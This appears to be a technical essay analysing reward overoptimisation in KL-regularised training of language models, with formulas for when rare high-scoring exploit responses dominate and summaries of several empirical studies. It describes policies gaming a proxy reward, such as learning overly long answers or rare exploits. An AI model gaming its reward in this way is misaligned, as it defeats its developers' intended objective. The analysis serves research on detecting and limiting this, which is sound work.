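π_β(b)/π_β(a) = [π0(b)/π0(a)]·exp((U(b) − U(a))/β).

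If b is rarer but scores higher, the two are equally likely at

β* = (U(b) − U(a)) / (log π0(a) − log π0(b)),

which is the reward gap divided by the difference in log-probability. For the good response and the exploit, the gap is 1 and the difference is 30 − 4.6 = 25.4, so β* is 0.039. In the earlier example of the crashing program, the correct answer and the wrong diagnosis have β* = 1/log 49 = 0.257, and the wrong diagnosis is indeed just ahead at β = 0.25. The formula also holds for groups of responses that share a score, with each group's total probability in place of a single one.

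With more than two responses, it helps to plot log π0(y) + λU(y) against λ. Each response is a straight line whose intercept is its base log-probability and whose slope is its proxy reward, and the most likely response has the highest line. In the example, the highest line belongs to the ordinary responses up to λ = 4.6, to the good ones from there to 25.4, and to the exploit after that. With finitely many responses, the highest line can change only finitely many times as λ grows, each time to a steeper one. The limit describes the exploit, but a run at β = 0.1 has λ = 10, where the good responses are still the most likely.

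The crossover is proportional to the reward gap but depends only logarithmically on rarity. Reducing an exploit's probability from e^−30 to e^−60 lowers its crossover to 0.018, a little under half its previous value. Extreme rarity therefore delays an exploit less than one might expect, and a rough estimate of the rarity is enough to place the crossover fairly well.

One can also solve for a safe β. Let D be the true reward lost when b replaces a. The expected loss is at most D times the odds of b against a, so it stays below ε if

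1/β ≤ [log(π0(a)/π0(b)) − log(D/ε)] / (U(b) − U(a)).

In the example, D is 11, and a tolerance of 0.1 requires β to be at least 0.048. If the exploit were a million times more harmful, β would have to be at least 0.145. This guarantee is non-asymptotic, but it requires bounds on the probability, score and harm of a response that perhaps nobody has seen.

### A limit that is accurate early

The normal case is much kinder. Suppose that U and V are jointly normal with mean zero and positive covariance. The limiting form of E[V | U > m] from Majka and El-Mhamdi is then rm, with r = Cov(U, V)/Var U. The exact value is easy to find. The mean of V at a given U is rU, so

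E[V | U > m] = r·E[U | U > m] = r·s·φ(z)/Q(z),

where s is the standard deviation of U, z = m/s is the threshold in standard deviations, φ is the standard normal density and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The ratio of the exact value to the limiting one is φ(z)/(z·Q(z)), whatever the covariance.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also derive a limiting form, C/m, for the correlation between U and V among the responses that pass, where the constant C depends on the variances and covariance. The last two columns below compare this form with the exact correlation when V and X are independent and V has twice the standard deviation of X, as in most of Kwa and colleagues' synthetic experiments.

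| Threshold z | Share passing | Mean V, exact ÷ limiting | Correlation, exact | Correlation, C/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.525 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.187 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.094 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.037 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

At one standard deviation the exact mean is about 52 per cent above the limiting formula. The gap is 9 per cent at three standard deviations and 4 per cent at five. For a rough forecast, the limit is already useful when one response in a thousand passes. It also errs on the safe side. For every z > 0, φ(z)/Q(z) lies between z and z + 1/z, so

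rm < E[V | U > m] < r·(m + s²/m).

The limiting formula is therefore a lower bound at every positive threshold, with a relative error of at most 1/z². Under exact joint normality, this gives a non-asymptotic guarantee.

The correlation formula is less accurate on the same variables. At one standard deviation it gives an impossible correlation of 2, and at five it is still nearly a fifth too high. So how soon a limit becomes accurate depends on the quantity as well as the distribution.

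### Why a rate is not yet a bound

Saying that the correlation "behaves like C/m" means that its ratio to C/m tends to 1 as m grows. The expression C/m + 10^9/m² also meets this condition, but when C = 1 and m = 1,000, it is about 1,000, while C/m is 0.001. A bound needs an inequality that holds for every m above a stated value, with constants that can be computed from known quantities.

Even a very fast rate can mislead. In the exploit example, the distance between the mean true reward and its limit of −10 is, for small β, about

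1.2 × 10^12 · e^(−1/β).

A theorem might state this as convergence "of order e^(−1/β)", which is faster than any power of β. At β = 0.1 the exponential factor is 0.000045, so a reader who assumed a moderate constant would conclude that the policy had almost reached its limit. The actual distance is 11. The constant is large because it contains the ratio of the good response's probability to the exploit's. The stated rate omits this ratio, which determines whether the policy is close to its limit at this β.

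### The long run in the theory of induction

Philosophers have argued about a similar gap since the 1930s. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach accepts Hume's conclusion that nobody can prove that inductive inferences lead to true predictions, but he offers a weaker defence. For him, the aim of induction is to find the limit of a frequency, such as the long-run share of tosses that land heads. The inductive rule is to posit that the frequency observed so far will persist. If the frequency has a limit, the rule will eventually find it, and if it has none, no method can. Reichenbach compares someone using the rule to a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could.

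The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts an objection from Wesley Salmon and Laurence BonJour that this places essentially no constraint on what one may posit in the short run, where people actually make inductions. Other rules reach the same limit by adding a correction that shrinks to zero. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, a coin lands heads twice in two tosses. The usual rule posits a long-run frequency of 1, while a rival posits 1/2, and both are certain to find the limit if there is one. Reichenbach thought the choice mattered little, because all such rules agree "if they are sufficiently continued". But the correction can be as large as one likes for the first billion tosses, so his argument gives no reason to prefer one rule to another for any number of tosses that a person will see.

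Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, grants the objection's premise and adds that after any number of observations, the observed frequency may still be as far from the limit as possible. He does not think this is devastating, because the rule is still guaranteed to find the limit if it exists, and never knowing whether one has reached it reflects the open-endedness of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further reply from Clark Glymour and Franz Huber, who argue that a method that succeeds in the short run will also succeed in the long run, so long-run success is at least necessary for short-run success.

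This reply does not carry over to regularisation. Observations accumulate, and a rule that settles on the right frequency will still have it later, but nobody has to keep lowering β. In the exploit example, the policy at β = 0.1 is nearly as good as a policy can be for that prompt, even though the limit is disastrous. So success in the limit is neither sufficient nor necessary for success at the strength in use, and a developer can reasonably stop at a β where the policy does well.

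### Limit properties and limit systems

The limit β → 0 does not always describe training with no penalty, although people often treat it as if it does. A distinction from the philosophy of physics shows when this treatment fails. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2011) defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system being studied, and an idealisation as a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the first one inexactly. Taking the limit of a property is always meant to give an approximation. Treating that limit as the property of some system "at infinity" needs a separate argument, and Norton gives three geometrical cases.

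- Stretch a capsule of radius 1 without end. Its ratio of surface area to volume tends to 2, and an infinite cylinder of the same radius also has a ratio of 2. Here the limit property and the limit system agree.
- Expand a sphere without end. The ratio is 3/r, which tends to 0, but there is no infinite sphere to have a ratio of 0.
- Stretch a sphere into an ever longer ellipsoid. The shape again tends to an infinite cylinder, but the ratio tends to 3π/4, about 2.36, and not to the cylinder's 2.

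All three situations occur in proxy optimisation. In the exploit example, the tilted policies converge to one that always gives the exploit, and its true reward of −10 equals the limit of their true rewards. With normal rewards, the mean true reward can grow without bound as β falls, but no policy exists at β = 0. Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy tails resembles the ellipsoid. The KL goes to 0, so the policies converge to the base policy, but their mean proxy reward goes to infinity while the base policy's is finite. A policy can therefore be almost identical to the base policy and still have a very different mean proxy reward.

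Ties in the proxy reward can also make the limit as β goes to 0 differ from the result of training with β set to exactly 0. Suppose a test gives every passing response U = 1 and every failing one U = 0. As β goes to 0, the tilted policy tends to the base policy restricted to passing responses, and its true reward tends to the average true reward of those responses under the base policy. With β set to exactly 0, every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that always gives the passing response with the lowest true reward, so training with no penalty may end at a different optimum from the limit.

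Norton advises relying on the finite systems when an infinite system conflicts with them. He also stresses that limits of properties can describe large finite systems extremely well, even if no infinite system has those limiting properties. His main example is phase transitions. The sharp jumps in the theory are limits, and in a real substance the change is too fast to distinguish from a jump.

### The case for limit theorems

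A limit theorem has no consequences for a given β, but it can refute a claim about all β because it covers every β below some threshold. The exploit example shows that bounded rewards and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy are not enough to guarantee a true reward above the base policy's at every β.

Limits also distinguish error tails that eventually outweigh the true reward from tails that do not, even when the two look alike at moderate strengths. Testing the limits shows which assumption they depend on. Theorem 4 fails without independence, which draws attention to how V and X vary together, and that matters at every β. The proofs can be more useful than the limits, since the repaired proof of Theorem 4 and the calculation for normal variables both produce intermediate inequalities.

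Limiting results are also often accurate well before the limit. In Geyer's example from animal breeding, one confidence interval from standard large-sample theory needed a correction by simulation with 500 individuals, but the correction made no difference with 2,000. Geyer argues that the sample size matters less than whether the log-likelihood of the actual data is close to quadratic, which one can check without taking a limit.

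This idea carries over directly, because Geyer notes that for an exponential family the curved part of the log-likelihood is proportional to a cumulant generating function. The tilted policies form such a family, with cumulant generating function K. If K is nearly quadratic between 0 and 1/β, the normal formula for the mean proxy reward is nearly right at that β. For a pass/fail score with a base pass rate of one half, the normal formula gives a pass rate of 0.625 at β = 2, where the exact value is 0.622. At β = 0.5 it gives 1.0 against 0.88, and at β = 0.1 it gives an impossible 3.0. This check applies only to the proxy reward. Checking the true reward would require knowing how V varies with U over the same range.

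Clifton (2019), in *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument*, suggests treating an asymptotic framework as a scientific model, which keeps the important features of a problem but may fit it poorly. Some frameworks fit better than others. Clifton's example is a class of estimators that look excellent under standard asymptotics but do badly on finite samples. Their faults appear in a framework where the unknown parameter changes as the sample grows.

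The same method works for the exploit if we make it rarer as β falls, so that β/β* keeps the value it has in the run. For a reward gap of 1, the odds of the exploit against the good response are exp[(1/β)(1 − β/β*)]. As β goes to 0, these odds go to 0 if the ratio is above 1 and to infinity if it is below 1. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 2.5, and the limit correctly predicts a mean true reward near 1. At β = 0.03 the ratio is 0.76, and the limit correctly predicts −10. The limit is less reliable close to the crossover. At β = 0.045 the ratio is 1.14 and the predicted true reward is 1, but the actual value is 0.56.

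## How many samples would the limiting behaviour need?

An exact optimum depends on the score of every possible response, including an exploit that the base policy would produce once in 10^13 draws. A training run scores far fewer responses than that and may never sample the ones that determine the limiting behaviour.

### Three policies

Computing the exact optimum, π_β, takes the probability and the score of every response.

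The sample optimum needs much less. Draw N responses y_1, …, y_N from the base policy, score them, and maximise the same penalised objective with a weight of 1/N on each draw in place of π0. The solution picks y_i with probability

exp(U(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(U(y_j)/β),

and it never gives a response from outside the sample.

The trained policy is the policy the algorithm returns when it stops. The algorithm samples responses from the base policy at first and from the updated policy later. Each update to the network's weights also changes the probabilities of responses that the run has never produced.

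The exact and sample optima can differ greatly at the same β. In the earlier example, where the exploit has base probability e^−30, the exact optimum at β = 0.03 has a mean true reward of −10. A million draws have about a one in ten million chance of including the exploit, so the sample optimum at the same β almost certainly has a mean true reward close to 1. At β = 0.1 the two optima nearly agree, and 460 draws are enough for a 99 per cent chance of including a good response.

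### The order of the limits

If N is fixed and β goes to 0, the sample optimum puts all its weight on the highest-scoring draw. This is best-of-N, and its mean proxy reward is the expected maximum of N scores. If N goes to infinity first, the sample optimum converges to π_β wherever π_β exists. As β then goes to 0, the mean proxy reward approaches the supremum of U, which is infinite for a normal distribution.

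For a standard normal proxy reward, the exact optimum has a mean of 1/β, while the expected maximum of N draws is at most √(2 log N). The ratio of the sample optimum's mean proxy reward to the exact optimum's goes to 0 as β goes to 0 at any fixed N, but to 1 as N goes to infinity at any fixed β. The two limits therefore do not commute, and for a run with a small β and a modest N, the ratio may be close to 0, close to 1, or neither.

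The sample optimum can match the exact optimum's mean only if √(2 log N) is at least 1/β. This means N must be at least exp(1/(2β²)), which is the exponential of the exact optimum's KL divergence.

| β | Mean U, exact optimum | KL (nats) | Minimum N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 5 × 10^21 |

The expected maximum of a million draws is about 4.9. With a sample of that size, lowering β much below 0.2 hardly changes the sample optimum, although the exact optimum keeps changing.

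A heavy-tailed proxy reward has no exact optimum at any β, but it has a sample optimum. If P(U > x) = x^−3, the highest of N scores is around N^(1/3), and its lead over the second-highest grows at the same rate. Once that lead is much larger than β, the sample optimum puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring sample. At any fixed β, the sample optimum therefore approaches best-of-N as N grows, and the penalty has almost no effect once N is large enough.

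### The sampling price of a heavy tail

With a tail of t^−3, the c/t construction behind Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 1 gains about 1.5c in mean proxy reward, and for large t

KL ≈ (c/t)·[log(ct²) − 1].

The base policy produces one response above t in every t³ draws.

| Gain in mean U | t | KL (nats) | Base draws per response above t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 0.082 | 10^6 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 10^9 |
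| 100 | 200,000 | 0.009 | 8 × 10^15 |

For a gain of 1.5, the KL is about [(2/3)·log n − 1]/n^(1/3), where n is the number of base draws per extreme response. The theorem takes the KL to zero, which requires n to go to infinity. Even reducing the KL to about a sixth takes a thousand times as many draws. A gain of 100 with a KL below 0.01 nats depends on responses with a total base probability of about 10^−16.

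Even these penalties are optimistic for anyone working from samples, because the construction spreads the extra probability over all responses above t. If sampling has turned up only one of them, the penalty is usually much larger, because it depends on that response's own probability, which is usually far smaller than the combined probability of them all.

Kwa and colleagues used the gradients of an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one had a reward of about 2.24. Its log-probability under their base model, Llama 2-chat, was about −1,340, or one in 10^582. A policy that gave this sequence one time in a hundred and otherwise matched the base model would have a KL of 13.35 nats, but its mean reward would rise by only about 0.026 (the subtraction they print comes to 0.019). Conditioning on a high reward would raise the mean far more for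 the same KL. So a directed search can find a response that no feasible amount of sampling would, but a policy that uses it even 1% of the time still incurs a large KL penalty.

### How slowly the true reward falls

Theorem 5 concerns true reward under selection, and there too one can attach a number of draws to the limit. Let the true reward V be standard normal, and let the error be independent of it with P(X > x) = x^−3 for x ≥ 1. A response with true reward v passes a high threshold t with probability

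(t − v)^−3 ≈ t^−3·(1 + 3v/t).

Weighting the distribution of V by this factor gives E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ 3·E0[V²]/t = 3/t. About one response in 1,000 has U ≥ 10, and the mean true reward of these responses is about 0.3. About one in a million has U ≥ 100, and the mean for these is about 0.03.

Best-of-N does slightly better, because the winning score is often below the scores typical of responses that pass t = N^(1/3). For large N its mean true reward is about 3.6/N^(1/3), or 0.36 at N = 1,000 and 0.036 at a million. Each tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as many draws. The limit of 0 describes best-of-1,000 poorly but is fairly good for best-of-1,000,000, where selecting on V itself would have reached 4.9. This collapse is mostly complete at a number of draws that a laboratory could make, so not every heavy-tail theorem needs impossible sample sizes.

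### When only rare responses earn a reward

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, bound how far the exact optimum can move when the proxy reward is zero except on a rare set of responses. Suppose that U lies between 0 and R, and that the base policy gives total probability p to the responses with U > 0. Then

TV(π_β, π0) ≤ (exp(R/β) − 1)·p.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses.

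The proof is short.

1. Write Z = 1 + H, where H = E0[exp(U/β) − 1]. The bracket is zero outside the rare set and at most exp(R/β) − 1 inside it, so H ≤ (exp(R/β) − 1)·p.
2. Since U is never negative, π_β(y) is at least π0(y)/Z for every response. The total probability that responses can lose is therefore at most 1 − 1/Z = H/(1 + H).
3. Total variation distance equals the total probability lost, and H/(1 + H) is at most H.

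With R = 1 and p = 10^−6, the bound is 0.022 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 it is 485, which is vacuous because total variation never exceeds 1. The bound becomes vacuous near β = R/log(1/p), or 0.072 here, which is roughly the crossover between the rare set and everything else.

Zeng and colleagues consider long reasoning problems, where the reward arrives only at the end and the base model almost never succeeds. Their bound implies that a penalised optimum may hardly differ from this failing base model. The same inequality is reassuring when the rare behaviour is an exploit. It also extends to proxies that reward ordinary responses, because the proof works with any starting policy. One can first tilt the base policy using the proxy without the exploit's excess reward, then treat the excess as a second tilt.

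In the exploit example, capping the proxy at 1 gives the exploit a probability of about 9 × 10^−12 at β = 0.05. Removing the cap can then move the policy by at most 0.0045 in total variation. True rewards span 11 units, so the exploit lowers the mean true reward by at most 0.05. This agrees with the exact mean of 0.95, but the calculation requires a bound on the exploit's base probability, which a developer may not have.

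A sample of N responses includes a member of the rare set with probability at most Np. The theorem's bound for the exact optimum replaces N with exp(R/β) − 1, so the exact optimum can exploit a rare set about as much as a sampler with exp(R/β) draws can. For R = 1, that is 22,000 draws at β = 0.1, 490 million at β = 0.05 and 3 × 10^14 at β = 0.03. The range of the reward matters as much as β, so if scores span 10 units, β = 0.1 corresponds to about 10^43 draws.

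### Slow training with a perfect reward

Even with unlimited samples, the trained policy would not reach the optimum quickly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse training with exact gradients, as though the optimiser could average over every response. They find that training speed depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy reward over responses from the current policy.

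Let v be the reward variance under the base policy, averaged over the training prompts, with all rewards between −1 and 1. For any reward function, including the true one, the training time needed to raise its mean by γ is at least

min{1 − exp(−γ/9), 1 − exp(−7/(3β))} / (8L²J²) · v^(−1/3).

L is the maximum response length in tokens, and J measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters during the run. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, in the limit of small steps. When the variance is low, the gradient and higher derivatives of the objective are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

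This bound is non-asymptotic, but its constants make it weak. For responses of 1,000 tokens, 8L² alone is eight million, and J could grow during training. The theorem is more useful for showing how the bound scales with v than for estimating a number of steps.

The slowdown can be severe when a single rare response has a high U. Suppose this response has base probability p and U = 1, while all others have U = 0, so the variance is about p. Suppose also that the policy is tabular, meaning each response has its own adjustable parameter. The gradient on the rare response's parameter is about p, and changing that parameter changes the response's probability by about p times as much. The probability therefore grows at a rate of about p² and takes about 1/p units of training time to become large. For p = e^−30, this is about 10^13 units, even with exact gradients.

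An accurate reward model can still make optimisation slow. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. They prove that for any tabular base policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, because the model gives nearly equal scores to all the probable responses. For the same policy, another model ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest, and optimising against it raises true reward in time of order 1/p, where p is that response's base probability. The theorem for this faster case requires a very small β, below about 0.00002 if p = 0.01 and the rarest response has probability e^−30.

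Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, for six passes over a set of prompts. A separate high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different shares of on-policy comparisons (pairs of responses that the base policy generated). They built a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

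| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

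The squeezed reward raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of passes, training on one proxy even raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward and 0.83 with the rise in true reward. On-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in true reward, while an average of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. Razin and colleagues say the negative sign should not be taken as general, because these figures rest on a handful of reward models, one of which they designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

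A second experiment used four public reward models with several base policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model differed between base policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the best true reward.

Multiplying all the scores by 10 would multiply the variance by 100. But it would also change the exact optimum in the same way as dividing β by 10, and it would amplify the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the trends.

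### What training can reach that sampling cannot

These calculations do not show that a run with a million responses is safe from an exploit whose probability under the base policy is 10^−9, because the responses sampled during training need not come from the base policy.

Response probabilities change during training. Suppose an exploit combines three features, each of which appears independently in one base response in 1,000, so the full combination has probability 10^−9. If each feature raises the proxy reward by itself, a few thousand draws are enough to find each one, and training can make them common one at a time until the combination is common too. If only the full combination raises the reward, training has no reward signal favouring the individual features, and the first success takes about a billion draws.

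Networks also generalise from common responses to rare ones. Let the proxy reward be a feature that is standard normal under the base policy, and suppose training can shift its mean. A shift of one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of half a nat from the current policy, and a few hundred draws are plenty to tell which direction increases the reward. Ten such shifts bring the mean to 10, its value under the exact optimum at β = 0.1. They take a few thousand draws in total, whereas the sample optimum would need at least 5 × 10^21. This assumes that the network can keep raising the feature beyond the range the base policy usually covers.

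Real exploits often have this sort of structure. A reward model that overrates length will usually score a somewhat longer answer above an ordinary one, so a policy can learn to write longer answers without ever sampling an extremely long one from the base policy. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, when training on a proxy ran long enough, the true reward levelled off early and sometimes fell. Ordinary training runs can therefore reach harmful errors, however unlikely the final responses were under the base policy.

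Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs that the word "samples" runs together: the number of responses an algorithm draws and the number for which it obtains a reward. They study policies whose log-probability ratio to the base policy is linear in d features of the response, apart from a normalising constant. Their measure of coverage is

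C = the largest value of π_β(y)/π0(y) over all prompts and responses,

which is at most exp(R/β). A small C means that the base policy already gives reasonable probability to whatever the optimum favours.

A small number of rewards can be enough in this setting even when C is huge. The reward depends on only d unknown numbers, so common responses provide information about rare ones. XPO, an algorithm designed to sample informative responses, needs on the order of d²·log(1/δ)/ε² rewards to come within ε of the best objective with probability 1 − δ, whatever the coverage. Online DPO, a simpler method that only samples from its current policy, can need as many rewards as the smaller of C and exp(R/β).

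Draws are harder to save. With R = 1, Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm must either query rewards for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or make a number of draws of order

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}.

The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class, so in the worst case, shifting probabilities and sharing features do not help enough to avoid it. The proof uses a problem with one good response that the algorithm will almost never see unless its parameters already point in nearly the right direction. To find it, the algorithm can either search over directions in d dimensions or draw about C responses from the base policy. Up to an unstated constant, the bound is only about 150 draws at β = 0.1 and d = 1,000, but about 7 × 10^10 at β = 0.02 and d = 125,000.

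Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs a number of draws proportional to C, up to factors polynomial in the other quantities. It draws many pairs from the base policy but collects rewards only for pairs that differ in a direction its data do not yet cover. It then fits a reward and uses rejection sampling, accepting high-scoring base draws more often, to approximate the tilted policy.

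Because C is a maximum, one rare response can make it large even when few samples are enough. In the exploit example at β = 0.1, C is 2.2 million entirely because of an exploit that the optimum produces only twice in ten million responses. The sample optimum does well there with 460 draws.

Coverage also looks much better when measured token by token. If a response has 30 tokens, each with probability 1/e given the ones before, the whole response has probability e^−30, but making any one token certain multiplies that token's probability by only about 2.7. Foster and colleagues show that token-level coverage can replace coverage of whole responses if the optimal policy can be written in the assumed form at each token. The algorithm then has to learn how promising a partial response is.

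Zeng and colleagues' experiments suggest that such information helps in practice. They added a training signal for partial progress on a symbolic mathematics task, using a 35-billion-parameter model. The model produced compiler-checked proofs for 23.7 per cent of problems, compared with 14.6 per cent under GRPO, which used only the final reward. They were testing their own method, on a task with a clear notion of progress, but the same mechanism could lead a policy to an exploit if partial versions of the exploit already score well. One over the base probability is therefore a reasonable estimate of the required number of draws only if the exploit is isolated, with no milder or partial version that the proxy prefers to ordinary responses.

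## What has been measured at the strengths used in practice?

Experiments on overoptimisation usually plot true reward against the KL divergence that a policy has reached, regardless of the combination of penalty, step size and stopping time that produced it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements cost too much to collect at every point of a curve, they used the score of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning with PPO. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

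### Two fitted curves

Let d = √KL. Gold scores are measured relative to the base policy's mean. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each method, with two positive coefficients, α and β. These are written as a and b here because β denotes the regularisation strength.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Peak at d = | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
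| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Back to the base level at | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b), and the curve returns to zero at twice that distance. If the gold score peaks at 4 nats, or n of about 150, the curve therefore predicts that best-of-n will do no better than the base policy at 16 nats, or n of about 24 million. (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

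Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The new results matched the prediction. However, they extended the range of d, the square root of the KL divergence, by only about 30 per cent. Doubling d from there would take about 6 × 10^17 draws.

Both curves fall without limit beyond the fitted range, and Gao and colleagues describe the second term as producing an unbounded loss in the limit of optimisation. The gold score in their experiment cannot fall without limit, because a fixed gold model has a lowest score over finitely many responses. The reinforcement-learning curve also fails close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite, as they acknowledge. They scaled the gold score to unit variance, and if its tails are no heavier than a standard normal's, no policy can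 raise it by more than √2·d. The fitted curve exceeds this bound when d is small enough.

A formula that they derive for retraining the reward model has the same defect. Suppose a run of total distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model and the same a and b. Adding up the stages gives

k·(d/k)·[a − b·log(d/k)] = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

As k grows, the predicted gain at a fixed distance goes to infinity. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some maximum k, and they leave finding that maximum to further research.

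The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For one question in the paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selects "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selects an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. By n = 30,000, the selected answer is about potholes and the gold score has risen to 0.55. The n at which the average peaks may therefore not be the best n for a particular prompt.

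KL is also a poor scale for comparing optimisers. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although PPO peaked at a higher gold score. A fitted curve in d therefore describes one optimiser and one family of reward models.

### Larger models and more data

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. More data helped above that number, but they found no clean law for how much it helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose such a law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses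 per prompt, which allows best-of-n up to about 8 nats.

For each proxy, they took the highest gold score along the best-of-n curve. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. The evidence against a line in log M is weaker. It explained 99.0 per cent, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) did better in the tests. The peaks are also optimistic, because finding them requires the gold score, which a developer would not have.

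The law comes from a simple model. True rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy within a KL budget K can then gain more than

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data part of this ceiling by 37 per cent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

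They also construct a procedure whose gain, in the limit, has the same form with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). The two expressions differ by a factor of only about √2 in reward, but the difference is much larger when choosing a budget. With p = 1 and M = 300,000, the suggested stopping point is about 6.7 nats using log(p√(2M)) and about 13.3 using log(1 + 2pM). In best-of-n, these correspond to 2,000 and 1.6 million draws.

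This model explains why gains level off, but it doesn't predict a downturn. Its proxy is the average true reward given the comparison data, so any policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, and a larger budget never lowers expected true reward. Real reward models evidently lack this property.

Aouad and colleagues obtained similar fits when they replaced best-of-n with exponential weights on the 8,192 responses. These weights are the sample optimum from the previous section with N = 8,192, so their KL from the pool can't exceed about 9 nats. They leave policy training to future work. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) covers the same kind of weighting with n fresh draws. In it, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues report that choosing a response by weight, instead of always taking the top-scoring one, reduces overoptimisation, and does so most when the proxy is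 poor.

Direct preference methods such as DPO fit the policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward, and finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits them too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The curve can't be extrapolated indefinitely, because it eventually goes below 0 and a win rate must lie between 0 and 1.

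### What holds a training run back

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs, so the tilted policy was not the formal target. The policy's drift was still limited, because PPO discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy and training stopped after a chosen number of steps.

Limiting the KL of each update does not cap the total KL from the base policy. Suppose each update shifts the mean of one normally distributed feature by μ standard deviations, so that the KL from the previous policy is μ²/2 nats. After T updates in the same direction, the KL from the base policy is T²μ²/2. A hundred updates of 0.001 nats each therefore give a total of 10 nats if they share a direction, but only about 0.1 if their directions are unrelated. Gao and colleagues observed that KL grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps, as it does when updates share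 a direction.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, it acted like early stopping. The gold score depended on the KL reached, not on the strength of the penalty, but the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL and so widened the gap between the two. They caution that this could depend on their training settings. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* says the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, though it may take more steps to get there. Lambert offers no experiment for this, so Gao and colleagues' measurement is stronger evidence, though it comes from one set-up.

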